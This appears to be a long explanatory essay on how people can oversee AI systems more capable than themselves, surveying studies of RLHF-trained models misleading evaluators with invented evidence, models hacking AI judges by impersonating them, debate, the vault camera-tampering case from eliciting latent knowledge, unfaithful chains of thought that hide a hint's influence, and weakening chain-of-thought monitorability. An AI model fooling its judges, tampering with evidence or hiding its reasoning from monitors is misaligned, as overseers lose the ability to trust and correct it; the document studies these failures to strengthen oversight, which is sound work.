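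Presentation can sway people too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates between two AI systems over who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by making them longer or filling them with jargon. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. The participants also had not read the story, so they could not check either side's account against it.

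### Training a model on approval

A system's arguments can become misleading even if the system has no intent to mislead. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the language model to get higher predicted ratings. This rewards answers that people approve of, including those with mistakes they fail to notice.

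In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten computing or engineering students had ten minutes to examine and run it.

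After the training, evaluators approved more of the models' work, but the work was correct hardly more often. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the story task, from 47 to 70 percent in another, and from 30 to 48 percent for programs. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story, and to write less readable programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. In the first version of the story task, evaluators therefore caught only 35 percent of wrong answers, down from 59 percent. If people caught 35 percent of the errors of a system that was right nine times out of ten, rejecting more than about 4 percent of its correct answers would mean rejecting more correct answers than wrong ones.

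*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, argues that this experiment had serious flaws. In the story task, the model that predicted ratings never received the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The model being trained received only the beginning of the story, which in about 87 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues repaired one version of the task and switched to a newer model. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

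Together, the two papers suggest that the effect depends on whether the evaluator can check the answer. When the rating model had the story, the easiest way to earn its approval was to be right, but without the story an answer only had to sound right. An overseer who cannot follow a superhuman system's work is in the same position as the rating model without the story. The comparison is imperfect, since a superhuman system could find the right answer, whereas the model in the original experiment usually could not.

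*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that RLHF raised the share of answers that got the highest satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. In a marketplace-based test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

AI judges are vulnerable to the same kind of training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them when an AI judge accepted their answers as correct. With one small judge, the share of a model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 62 to 100 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 2 percent. With the strongest judge, accuracy stayed roughly flat, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from about a fifth at the start to about half late in training. One solution it accepted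 was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less badly by the end. Wang could not separate this from the effect of the gap between judge and model, since there were only twelve pairs of judge and model. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the experiment is weak evidence about judges much less capable than the model.

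### Two AI systems argue before a judge

A second AI system might help overseers judge the arguments of a persuasive one. In AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems defend opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. If the sepsis system argued for waiting and left out the patient's weak heart, its opponent could win by pointing to the scan. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that the judge would need to assess only the points in dispute.

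Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer to a weaker judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge. It also summarises earlier experiments in which researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate with the consultant than with debaters.

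Many of those experiments simulated the gap between judge and debater by letting only the debaters read a story, so a debater could win by quoting the right passage. This tests whether debate brings out evidence the judge hasn't seen, which would help a doctor with no time to read a thousand-page record, but not whether she could judge reasoning that is beyond her. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage of debate shrank when the judge could read the text too.

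More recent experiments have used real differences in knowledge or ability. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Neither copy had privileged access to the answers. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

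Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy among people who instead questioned a single consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which was not a significant change. When the researchers pooled several participants' judgements in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

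Debate clearly helped these people, but their accuracy of 57.6 percent was not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. If they were equally accurate about true and false statements, they would improve on an AI system only if it was right in fewer than about 58 of 100 disagreements. Their most confident answers, about 28 percent of the total, were right 75 percent of the time. That corresponds to a ratio of about 3, but improving on a system that is right nine times out of ten requires a ratio above 9. A debate between experts in front of a doctor would probably give better results than one between chatbots in front of the public, but how much better is unknown.

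AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. In the same experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Elasky and colleagues investigated what determines whether debate helps. Their judges assessed solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles and could see the whole problem, so no evidence was hidden from them. A stronger model wrote each solution, and in the debate condition a copy of that model acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree.

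Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges did less checking of their own when they had a critic. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges did its own checking 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic but only 16 to 31 percent of the time with one, when it tended to summarise the criticism instead.

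Where debate worked, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected roughly the same share of the right ones. This helps meet the condition c / f > g / b, but even a small rise in rejections of right solutions could cancel the gain. If a system is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, rejecting ten percentage points more of its wrong choices corrects one extra decision, but rejecting just over one percentage point more of its right choices offsets that gain.

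One of the successful pairings is encouraging for weak overseers. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5 percent of the logic puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 percent. Debate still helped because each puzzle came with worked examples, so a critic could point out a grid where the proposed rule failed and the judge could check it.

### Debate as a way of training

Debate may be more useful for training a system than for judging its finished answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on hard mathematics problems, with rewards from a smaller judge model that had no access to the correct answers. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to exploit it. About 30 percent of the way through training, roughly 90 percent of the model's answers included remarks that impersonated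 the judge or a critic. The judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

The researchers then trained the model to also act as a critic, rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and did not collapse afterwards, compared with a peak of 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers. Even when the researchers told the model to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, although a model that has learned to deceive would be a harder test.

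This gap was small, since the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The researchers simulated a larger one by stopping the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limiting the verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff, and it easily swayed the judge by inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the damage.

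Even with the normal judge, a critic without a word limit wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little space to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training would by default teach models to fool the judge.

A further test bears directly on the fourth premise. The researchers used the true answers to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The model could learn to recognise correct solutions, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of them.

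### Solutions that are easier to check

Developers can also train a system, without an opponent, to write answers that a weaker judge can check. Elasky and colleagues describe work by Kirchner and colleagues (2024) on prover-verifier games, which train a strong model, over repeated rounds, to write solutions that a small model can evaluate. This makes the solutions more legible, but they can still be wrong, so the method helps only if the judge notices the errors that clear writing exposes.

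Machine-checked proofs are the extreme case. Lean's kernel rejects practically every invalid proof and accepts valid ones, so it satisfies the condition however good the system is. People checking ordinary arguments can make a mistake at any step, and the mistakes add up. Suppose a doctor checks a treatment plan of 20 steps and rejects it if any step looks wrong. If she wrongly objects to 1 percent of sound steps, she will reject about 18 percent of sound plans. To oversee a system that is right nine times out of ten, while catching 60 percent of its bad plans, she could wrongly object to at most about one sound step in 290. Breaking an argument into small steps therefore helps only if the overseer can check each step almost perfectly, or can look again before rejecting the whole argument.

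Breaking an argument into steps is also not enough to make it honest. Kenton and colleagues trained their model, without a critic, to present its solutions in short, numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

An overseer can also have an AI assistant look for problems. Finding a flaw often takes far more work than confirming it. A programmer might need hours to find the one line in a large program that leaks patients' names, but only a minute to check that line. Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which critiques by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the models sometimes invented problems. In their own experiments, a single critique helped about as much as a full debate with rebuttals. The least demanding arrangement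 that still helps may therefore be one answer, one independent critique and a judge who checks the critique.

An assistant that argues with the overseer may be less useful. In one condition that Carro and colleagues tested, people who had read a debate discussed it with two language models, one assigned to each answer. The discussion gave them more arguments but no new way to check them, and their accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which was not a significant improvement.

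### Judges far weaker than the system

No experiment has tested a human judge against a system far more capable than human experts, but some results suggest what would happen as the gap in ability grows. Elasky and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues (2025) found that all four kinds of oversight they measured in games succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap. Elasky and colleagues also mention obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but hard for a judge to evaluate. If such an argument has a flaw somewhere in a long chain of reasoning and the honest side cannot locate it, the judge doesn't know which step to check.

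The size of the gap matters less when the overseer can check the decisive point, as in the logic puzzles. But if a recommendation depends on weighing many measurements slightly better than the doctor does, a critic may have no evidence she can check. If two systems disagreed about the weights, she would do better to judge them by their track records than by their style of argument.

The fourth premise is therefore true of some reasons and false of others, and a hospital can find out which. It could mix recommendations it knows are wrong into a training exercise and count how many wrong and how many good recommendations doctors reject. Estimating f takes many cases, since a doctor who wrongly rejects 1 percent of good recommendations would do so only about three times in 300. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than the system's own, which would make doctors seem better at catching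 mistakes than they are. The hospital would need to repeat the exercise whenever developers retrained the system on doctors' approval, because Wang's strongest judge, though itself unchanged, went from accepting a fifth of wrong answers to accepting half.

The hospital could then use the results to decide when a doctor may overrule the system. It might let her do so because of a recorded allergy, a missing test or a misread scan, if the exercise showed that such objections were right often enough. If she had only a general sense that the argument was weak, she could ask for a second opinion or another test before acting. If the wrong treatment could kill the patient, the hospital could accept many more false alarms.

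## When the system's real reasons matter

A doctor who judges reasons well may still be judging reasons that played no part in producing the recommendation. According to the argument's fifth premise, justifying reasons suffice even when they did not cause the recommendation.

The premise is true in mathematics, because Lean's kernel checks a proof regardless of how or why its author found it. It also holds in medicine when the doctor can check everything relevant. Penicillin is the wrong drug for a patient who is severely allergic to it, even if the system advised against it only because its developer earns more from a rival drug.

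In other cases, the overseer needs to know something about how the system reached its decision. She may be able to check only some of the reasons, the system may later make decisions under different conditions, or it may serve a goal she hasn't been told about.

### How good reasons can mislead

Suppose the system justifies a recommendation with a summary of a 400-page record that the doctor has no time to read. How much the doctor should rely on the summary depends on how the system produced it. If the system lists the facts that most affected its estimate, the summary might look strong for 90 percent of right recommendations and 10 percent of wrong ones. If the system chooses a treatment first and then searches the record for support, the summary might look strong for 90 percent of right recommendations and 60 percent of wrong ones. A doctor who thought the recommendation was as likely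 right as wrong should become 90 percent confident after reading a strong summary of the first kind, but only 60 percent confident after reading one of the second kind, even if the two summaries are identical.

A different problem arises when conditions change. Suppose the sepsis system recommends a vasopressor for everyone in the heart ward, where 90 percent of patients have weak hearts. The doctor checks the scans and finds a good reason for the recommendation in those patients. Then the hospital starts sending other kinds of patients to the ward, and the share with weak hearts falls to 40 percent, but the system still recommends the vasopressor for everyone. The earlier justifications were true, but nobody could have predicted the errors from them. A doctor who still checked every scan would catch these errors, but a hospital that had relaxed its checks because of the good results would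 miss them.

An unstated goal can do harm even when every decision is defensible. A practical version of the comparative standard allows a small margin, such as two percentage points of survival. A developer could tune a system to prefer one company's drug whenever its survival rate is no more than 1.5 points below that of the best alternative. Every choice would fall within the margin, and the system could cite real advantages of the drug each time. But if the preference lowered the chance of survival by 1.5 points for each of 10,000 patients, 150 more would die. An engineer could detect the preference by swapping the manufacturers' names in the records and running the system again.

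### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which the overseer's evidence is false. An AI system operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a given sequence of actions. People rate the forecast footage, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the actions with the highest predicted rating. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but anyone can see whether the footage shows the diamond still on its pedestal.

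Some plans earn a high rating without protecting the diamond, for example by letting a thief swap it for a fake or by making the camera show a false picture. Such plans may be rare, but the search can favour them. Suppose 10,000 of a million plans stop the thief after a visible struggle, and people rate this footage 95 out of 100. If a single plan covers the lens with a perfect picture of a quiet room and scores 100, the system will choose that plan. A more powerful search considers more plans, so it is more likely to find one like this.

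Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera, and people would need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the system instead. To forecast the false picture correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations, and in this sense it "knows" about the tampering. Engineers could train another part, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" But people can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand, so the engineers would have to hope that the reporter stays honest in situations people don't understand.

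Two very different reporters could do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of events into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sets out their answers for two situations in which the footage is the same:

| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
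|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | The diamond | Yes | No |

The second situation never occurs in training, because people can't label a theft they can't detect. Training doesn't favour the translator even when all the labels are correct, and it favours the simulator when some are wrong. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases, a perfect translator's answers differ from 100 of the labels, while a perfect simulator's answers match them all.

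In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to obtain the translator. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it had a counterexample to every main family of proposals. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the footage stays the same. But a reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among the events a person would consider possible.

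Another idea was to penalise answers that change abruptly. Suppose a thief raises a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames. The translator's answers barely change from one attempt to the next, but the simulator's answer flips once the screen moves too fast to see. However, a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then be a tiny change inside the predictor but a huge change in the world it describes, so the translator's answers could change more abruptly than the simulator's.

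The models in these counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a strategy if they can describe one plausible scenario in which it fails. They do not estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator.

### Accepting the wrong plan

In the vault example, an overseer can apply the comparative standard and still lose the diamond. Suppose the best plan people could propose is to post two guards at the door. The forecast footage looks tense for the guards' plan but calm for the system's, with the diamond still on its pedestal. The overseer rates the system's plan higher, so it meets the acceptance condition. If the guards would have kept the diamond safe and the system's plan would not, the soundness condition fails. Asking for reasons doesn't help her if they come from a human simulator, which will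 give whatever reasons would convince someone who believed the footage.

She does not know that the diamond is gone. This fact is about the vault, not the system, and it is a justifying reason to reject the plan. She cannot observe it, so she has to rely on a report, and the report is useful only if it depends on what the predictor has computed rather than on what she would believe. She therefore needs a causal fact about the reporter to learn the justifying reason for rejecting the plan.

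If the reporter answers that the camera is not showing what is really happening, she can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works. In a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra writes that how the diamond was stolen could be beyond human comprehension, as long as people can understand that it is no longer in the room.

The same thing could happen in a hospital. Developers might train a successor to the sepsis system on doctors' ratings of patients' charts six hours after treatment. A vasopressor can raise the blood pressure on the chart while some organs receive less blood. The system might therefore learn to recommend whatever makes the chart look best, and to a doctor who checked the chart, its advice would appear to have worked. She would need an honest answer about whether anything was wrong that the chart did not show.

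### Testing what a model says about itself

The obvious place to look for a language model's real reasons is its chain of thought. Researchers test the chain's faithfulness mainly by changing its text or the question the model was asked.

In the first kind of test, researchers cut the chain of thought short or insert mistakes, then see whether the answer changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Lanham and colleagues in which the answer often stayed the same, which suggests that it did not depend on the written steps. The paper attributes this to training, which scores the chain of thought by the answer it leads to. A model can reach that answer without following the steps it has written.

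In the second kind of test, researchers plant a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly answered that Pope Urban II's remarks about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimages. When the researchers added that a "Stanford professor" preferred the answer about trade routes, the model switched to that answer. The hint was the only difference between the two questions, so it very probably caused the switch. If a chain of thought contains only historical reasons for the new answer, it has left out the real cause. Researchers collect many such switches and count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint.

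*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known results, which come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. The study used six kinds of hint. Among the answers that a hint had changed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. The study also examined reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flaw in how training scores its answers. When training made models use the hints more, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

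Young repeated the test on twelve models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged some types of hint far less often than others, and the average was 53.9 percent for hints that suggested the user's preferred answer.

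Which text the overseer reads also matters. A keyword search found that about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. A doctor who saw only the final answer would usually not learn of the hint's influence, even when the model had acknowledged it in its chain of thought.

All these percentages are approximate, because someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates can vary even more with the kind of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent.

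Even a high score would leave two problems. Li and colleagues point out that a chain of thought that mentions a hint may misdescribe how the hint affected the answer. Researchers can also test only for influences they think of planting. A hospital that suspected the ward influenced the system could test for that, but it might never think to test for the brand of scanner.

### Catching misbehaviour without faithful reasoning

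An overseer who only wants to stop harmful actions may not need a faithful chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers have monitors read models' reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave. A monitor can be a person or another AI model. If an agent writes that it will delete a log to hide a mistake, the monitor should stop it, whether or not that sentence played a part in the computation. Young reports that Baker and colleagues similarly think a chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring even if it is not faithful.

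Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a given monitor can detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline. Their two experiments show that evidence of either faithfulness or monitorability does not establish the other.

In the first experiment, the open model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern in its internal values that accompanied the written step of identifying a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the written reasoning was connected to the computation. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses correctly only 42 percent of the time, even though it also had the correct answers. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 percent.

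The jury accepted one analysis in which certain null characters, which mark the end of a text in memory, would supposedly make a program reserve too little space. This flaw could not occur, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The monitor lacked the competence to judge the reasoning, so making the reasoning more faithful would not have helped.

The second experiment used hints like the one about the professor. A monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 cases, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so reading the chain of thought had not improved the monitor's accuracy. The researchers then tried seven ways to find where in the model the hint took effect, and none succeeded. The experiment was small and did not show whether the reasoning was faithful.

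A hospital that monitors the sepsis system could therefore catch many bad recommendations and still not know what the system would do when the heart ward took in different patients. Predicting that requires knowing what the system's recommendations depend on.

### Monitoring in late 2026

Reading the chain of thought works best when a model cannot solve a task without writing out its reasoning and cannot easily control what it writes. Both conditions are weakening. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the models' lack of control as reassuring. By November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* predicted that models would become harder to monitor this way as they became more intelligent.

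The November study found that models with lower perplexity after initial training, meaning they predict text better, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. If the link holds, developers make models harder to monitor through ordinary improvements.

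The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working and are better at leaving out specified content when told to. The news report adds that AISI tested the second ability by instructing models to use it, and gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

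Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for containing information about the model's own output. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. The method improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through earlier training. They have not shown that it would keep working as models need to write down less of their reasoning.

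### A second, imperfect signal

If the text is becoming less informative, an overseer might look at the computation itself. A deceptive system can write whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. This is much of the appeal of Amodei's hope for a kind of MRI scan for AI.

In 2025 Neel Nanda, who did much to popularise mechanistic interpretability, argued that it would probably not detect deception reliably in very advanced systems. He had once believed it was the realistic route to reliable safeguards, but came to think that its supporters judged behavioural tests more strictly than their own methods. The tools for separating a network's concepts, such as sparse autoencoders, introduce errors. It is also very hard to prove that a network contains no deception, because even if researchers understood 99 percent of it and found none, there could still be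 some in the remaining one percent.

Nanda did not conclude that the work was useless. Looking inside a model can add a signal that fails for different reasons than other checks do. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20 percent of deceptive recommendations, and a test of the model's internal values misses 40 percent. If their failures are unrelated, only 8 percent get past both. If the internal test misses everything the monitor misses, adding it catches nothing more. A fairly poor test can therefore be well worth adding if its failures are independent of the monitor's.

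There is some evidence that the two kinds of check can differ in this way. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which it sometimes invented plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The researchers could see this in a map of the model's internal steps but not in the text.

Using two tests also produces more false alarms than using one. Suppose each test wrongly flags 2 percent of honest recommendations, again independently, and one recommendation in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 recommendations, the two tests would catch 92 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 3,960 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 44 would be real. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to investigate a recommendation, but seldom enough to reject it.

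Nanda also recommended several tests of behaviour that do not require an account of how the network works. Researchers can ask many copies of a model the same question, with no way for the copies to coordinate their answers, and look for inconsistencies. They can set up situations that tempt the model to misbehave. They can also edit its chain of thought so that it appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it, then see whether it acts differently.

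### The causal facts worth asking for

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (the steps it took). An overseer usually doesn't need to know the steps, such as which of two equivalent calculations the sepsis system performed. But she may badly need to know whether the ward, the manufacturer or the presence of a monitor affects its recommendations. Engineers can often find out by changing only that detail and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

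The hospital should also know what training rewarded. "It minimises deaths in hospital" and "it maximises doctors' approval" are short causal accounts, and each indicates where the system's reasons are likely to mislead. A developer can supply this information from its own records without looking inside the network. It does not establish what goal the system acquired, since a system can learn to pursue something that merely correlated with the reward, but it shows the hospital what to test for first.

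It also matters whether the system can affect the evidence people use to check it. In the vault example, the plan succeeded because the system's actions could affect the camera. A hospital's engineers can examine its system's permissions to see whether it can edit patients' records, choose which test results appear on the doctor's screen or change the settings of its own monitoring. They can then remove any permissions it does not need. This would not prevent every deception, because the treatment itself also affects what the chart shows.

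The hardest thing to establish is whether the system's reports depend on what it has computed or on what the doctor would believe. A hospital could test this by giving the system a blood result that counts against the treatment, keeping it off the doctor's screen, and asking the system whether anything speaks against the treatment. A human simulator would say no, because the doctor has not seen the result. But this kind of test could not detect a system that reports honestly only when the hospital could eventually discover the truth.

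The doctor cannot establish any of this at the bedside, so the hospital or a regulator must do so before she uses the system. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning should list each link the claim depends on, from the computation to the written reasoning, the output and the monitor, and mark each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their example, a university audits an AI tutor that may defer to false claims of authority. The evidence supports using a monitor to flag answers that such claims have swayed, but not showing students the chain of thought as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

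## What the people affected are owed, in political theory and law

Suppose such tests give a hospital good evidence that the sepsis system chooses treatments better than its doctors do. A patient may still ask what gives anyone the right to treat her on the system's advice. The question is more pressing when a government acts on an AI system's advice, because it can impose its choice on people who disagree. If an AI system designs a better road charge than any official could, drivers who never agreed to it still have to pay.

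An overseer can use the comparative standard to decide whether to accept a choice. Philosophers disagree about whether a choice shown to be better is therefore legitimate, and the standard does not settle that question.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that authority is legitimate when it serves the people subject to it. On this "service conception", a person should treat someone else's directives as binding if following them makes her better at acting on the reasons she already has. A doctor, for example, has reason to give her patients the treatment most likely to save them. If following an AI system would lead her to choose that treatment more often, Raz's test favours following it, whether or not she knows how it works.

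The test applies separately to each person and subject. The sepsis system could pass it for most patients but fail it for those whose viable treatments vary widely, because it did no better than doctors in those cases. Raz also excluded matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, so even a matchmaking program with an excellent record would have no authority over whom anyone marries.

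Raz thought that authorities should base their directives on the reasons that apply to the people they direct. A system that recommends the right drug because its developer profits from the drug breaks this rule. But Raz did not think that the binding force of each directive depends on whether the authority followed the rule. Someone who accepts his service conception of authority can therefore usually accept a decision without a faithful explanation of it.

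The political philosopher David Estlund objects that knowing better does not give someone authority over others. A dietitian may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but that does not entitle her to take the food off his plate. Estlund thinks political authority has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. An AI system's record could settle part of that disagreement, such as whose traffic forecasts are most accurate, but not who should decide how much drivers give up for residents' cleaner air.

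The objection is weak when the person affected can refuse. Dave, the man with late-stage cancer, keeps the right to decide even if an AI system knows more than his doctor, because nobody may treat him without his consent. When a decision binds people who object to it, someone with authority has to adopt it. An elected council can adopt the road charge after hearing the case for it, and drivers then have to pay because the council voted for it.

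In practice, an adviser can become the decision-maker. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but not let it determine the sentence. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this arrangement depends on judges being able to exercise independent judgement. If a council's adviser is usually right when the two disagree, the council may end up approving whatever the adviser proposes.

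### Reasons that citizens can assess

The political philosopher John Rawls held that the use of political power is legitimate only if officials can justify it by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens must therefore be able to assess the reasons, which is why Rawls called them "public". Officials must also sincerely believe their reasons are sufficient. A councillor who first took an interest in the road charge because traffic kept her awake can still defend it by its effect on children's lungs, provided she believes this justifies it. She could also use an argument that an AI system wrote, if she had checked it and found it convincing. Rawls's public reason requires justifying reasons but does not seem to require a causal account.

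The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure draws a stricter conclusion, that organisations should have a legal duty to be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Human reasoning is often opaque too, but Maclure thinks that institutional processes such as court proceedings and administrative review make up for this, and that opaque AI has no equivalent.

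Da Silva, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that medical AI does have one. Before doctors use a new tool, researchers typically test it in trials, a regulator reviews its safety, and a public health service may decide whether to pay for it. This process provides reasons for using the tool and opportunities to challenge those reasons, and Da Silva argues that public reason requires no more. Da Silva imagines a tool that keeps performing well in many populations, although an analysis of its inputs gives a bizarre explanation for its recommendations. Regulators might investigate the anomaly, but Da Silva would leave the tool on the market.

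Da Silva defends only tools that have passed rigorous testing, mainly lower-risk ones. The defence is convincing when many similar patients receive a treatment and doctors can measure the results. It helps less with a road charge, which no clinical trial can test, or with Sam, who was refused a loan and wants to know whether the bank treated him properly.

### Whether governors and governed need comparable minds

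Rost argues that these theories share an unstated assumption that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. To test this assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with binding authority over a limited area, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions have the legal power to suspend the system.

Rost calls reasoning opaque if people cannot get access to it, and incomprehensible if they could not follow it even with full access. COMPAS used a simple calculation but was opaque because its developer kept it a trade secret. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because judges and readers think in similar ways. The superintelligent system's reasoning would be incomprehensible, so Rost concludes that citizens could not assess its justifications.

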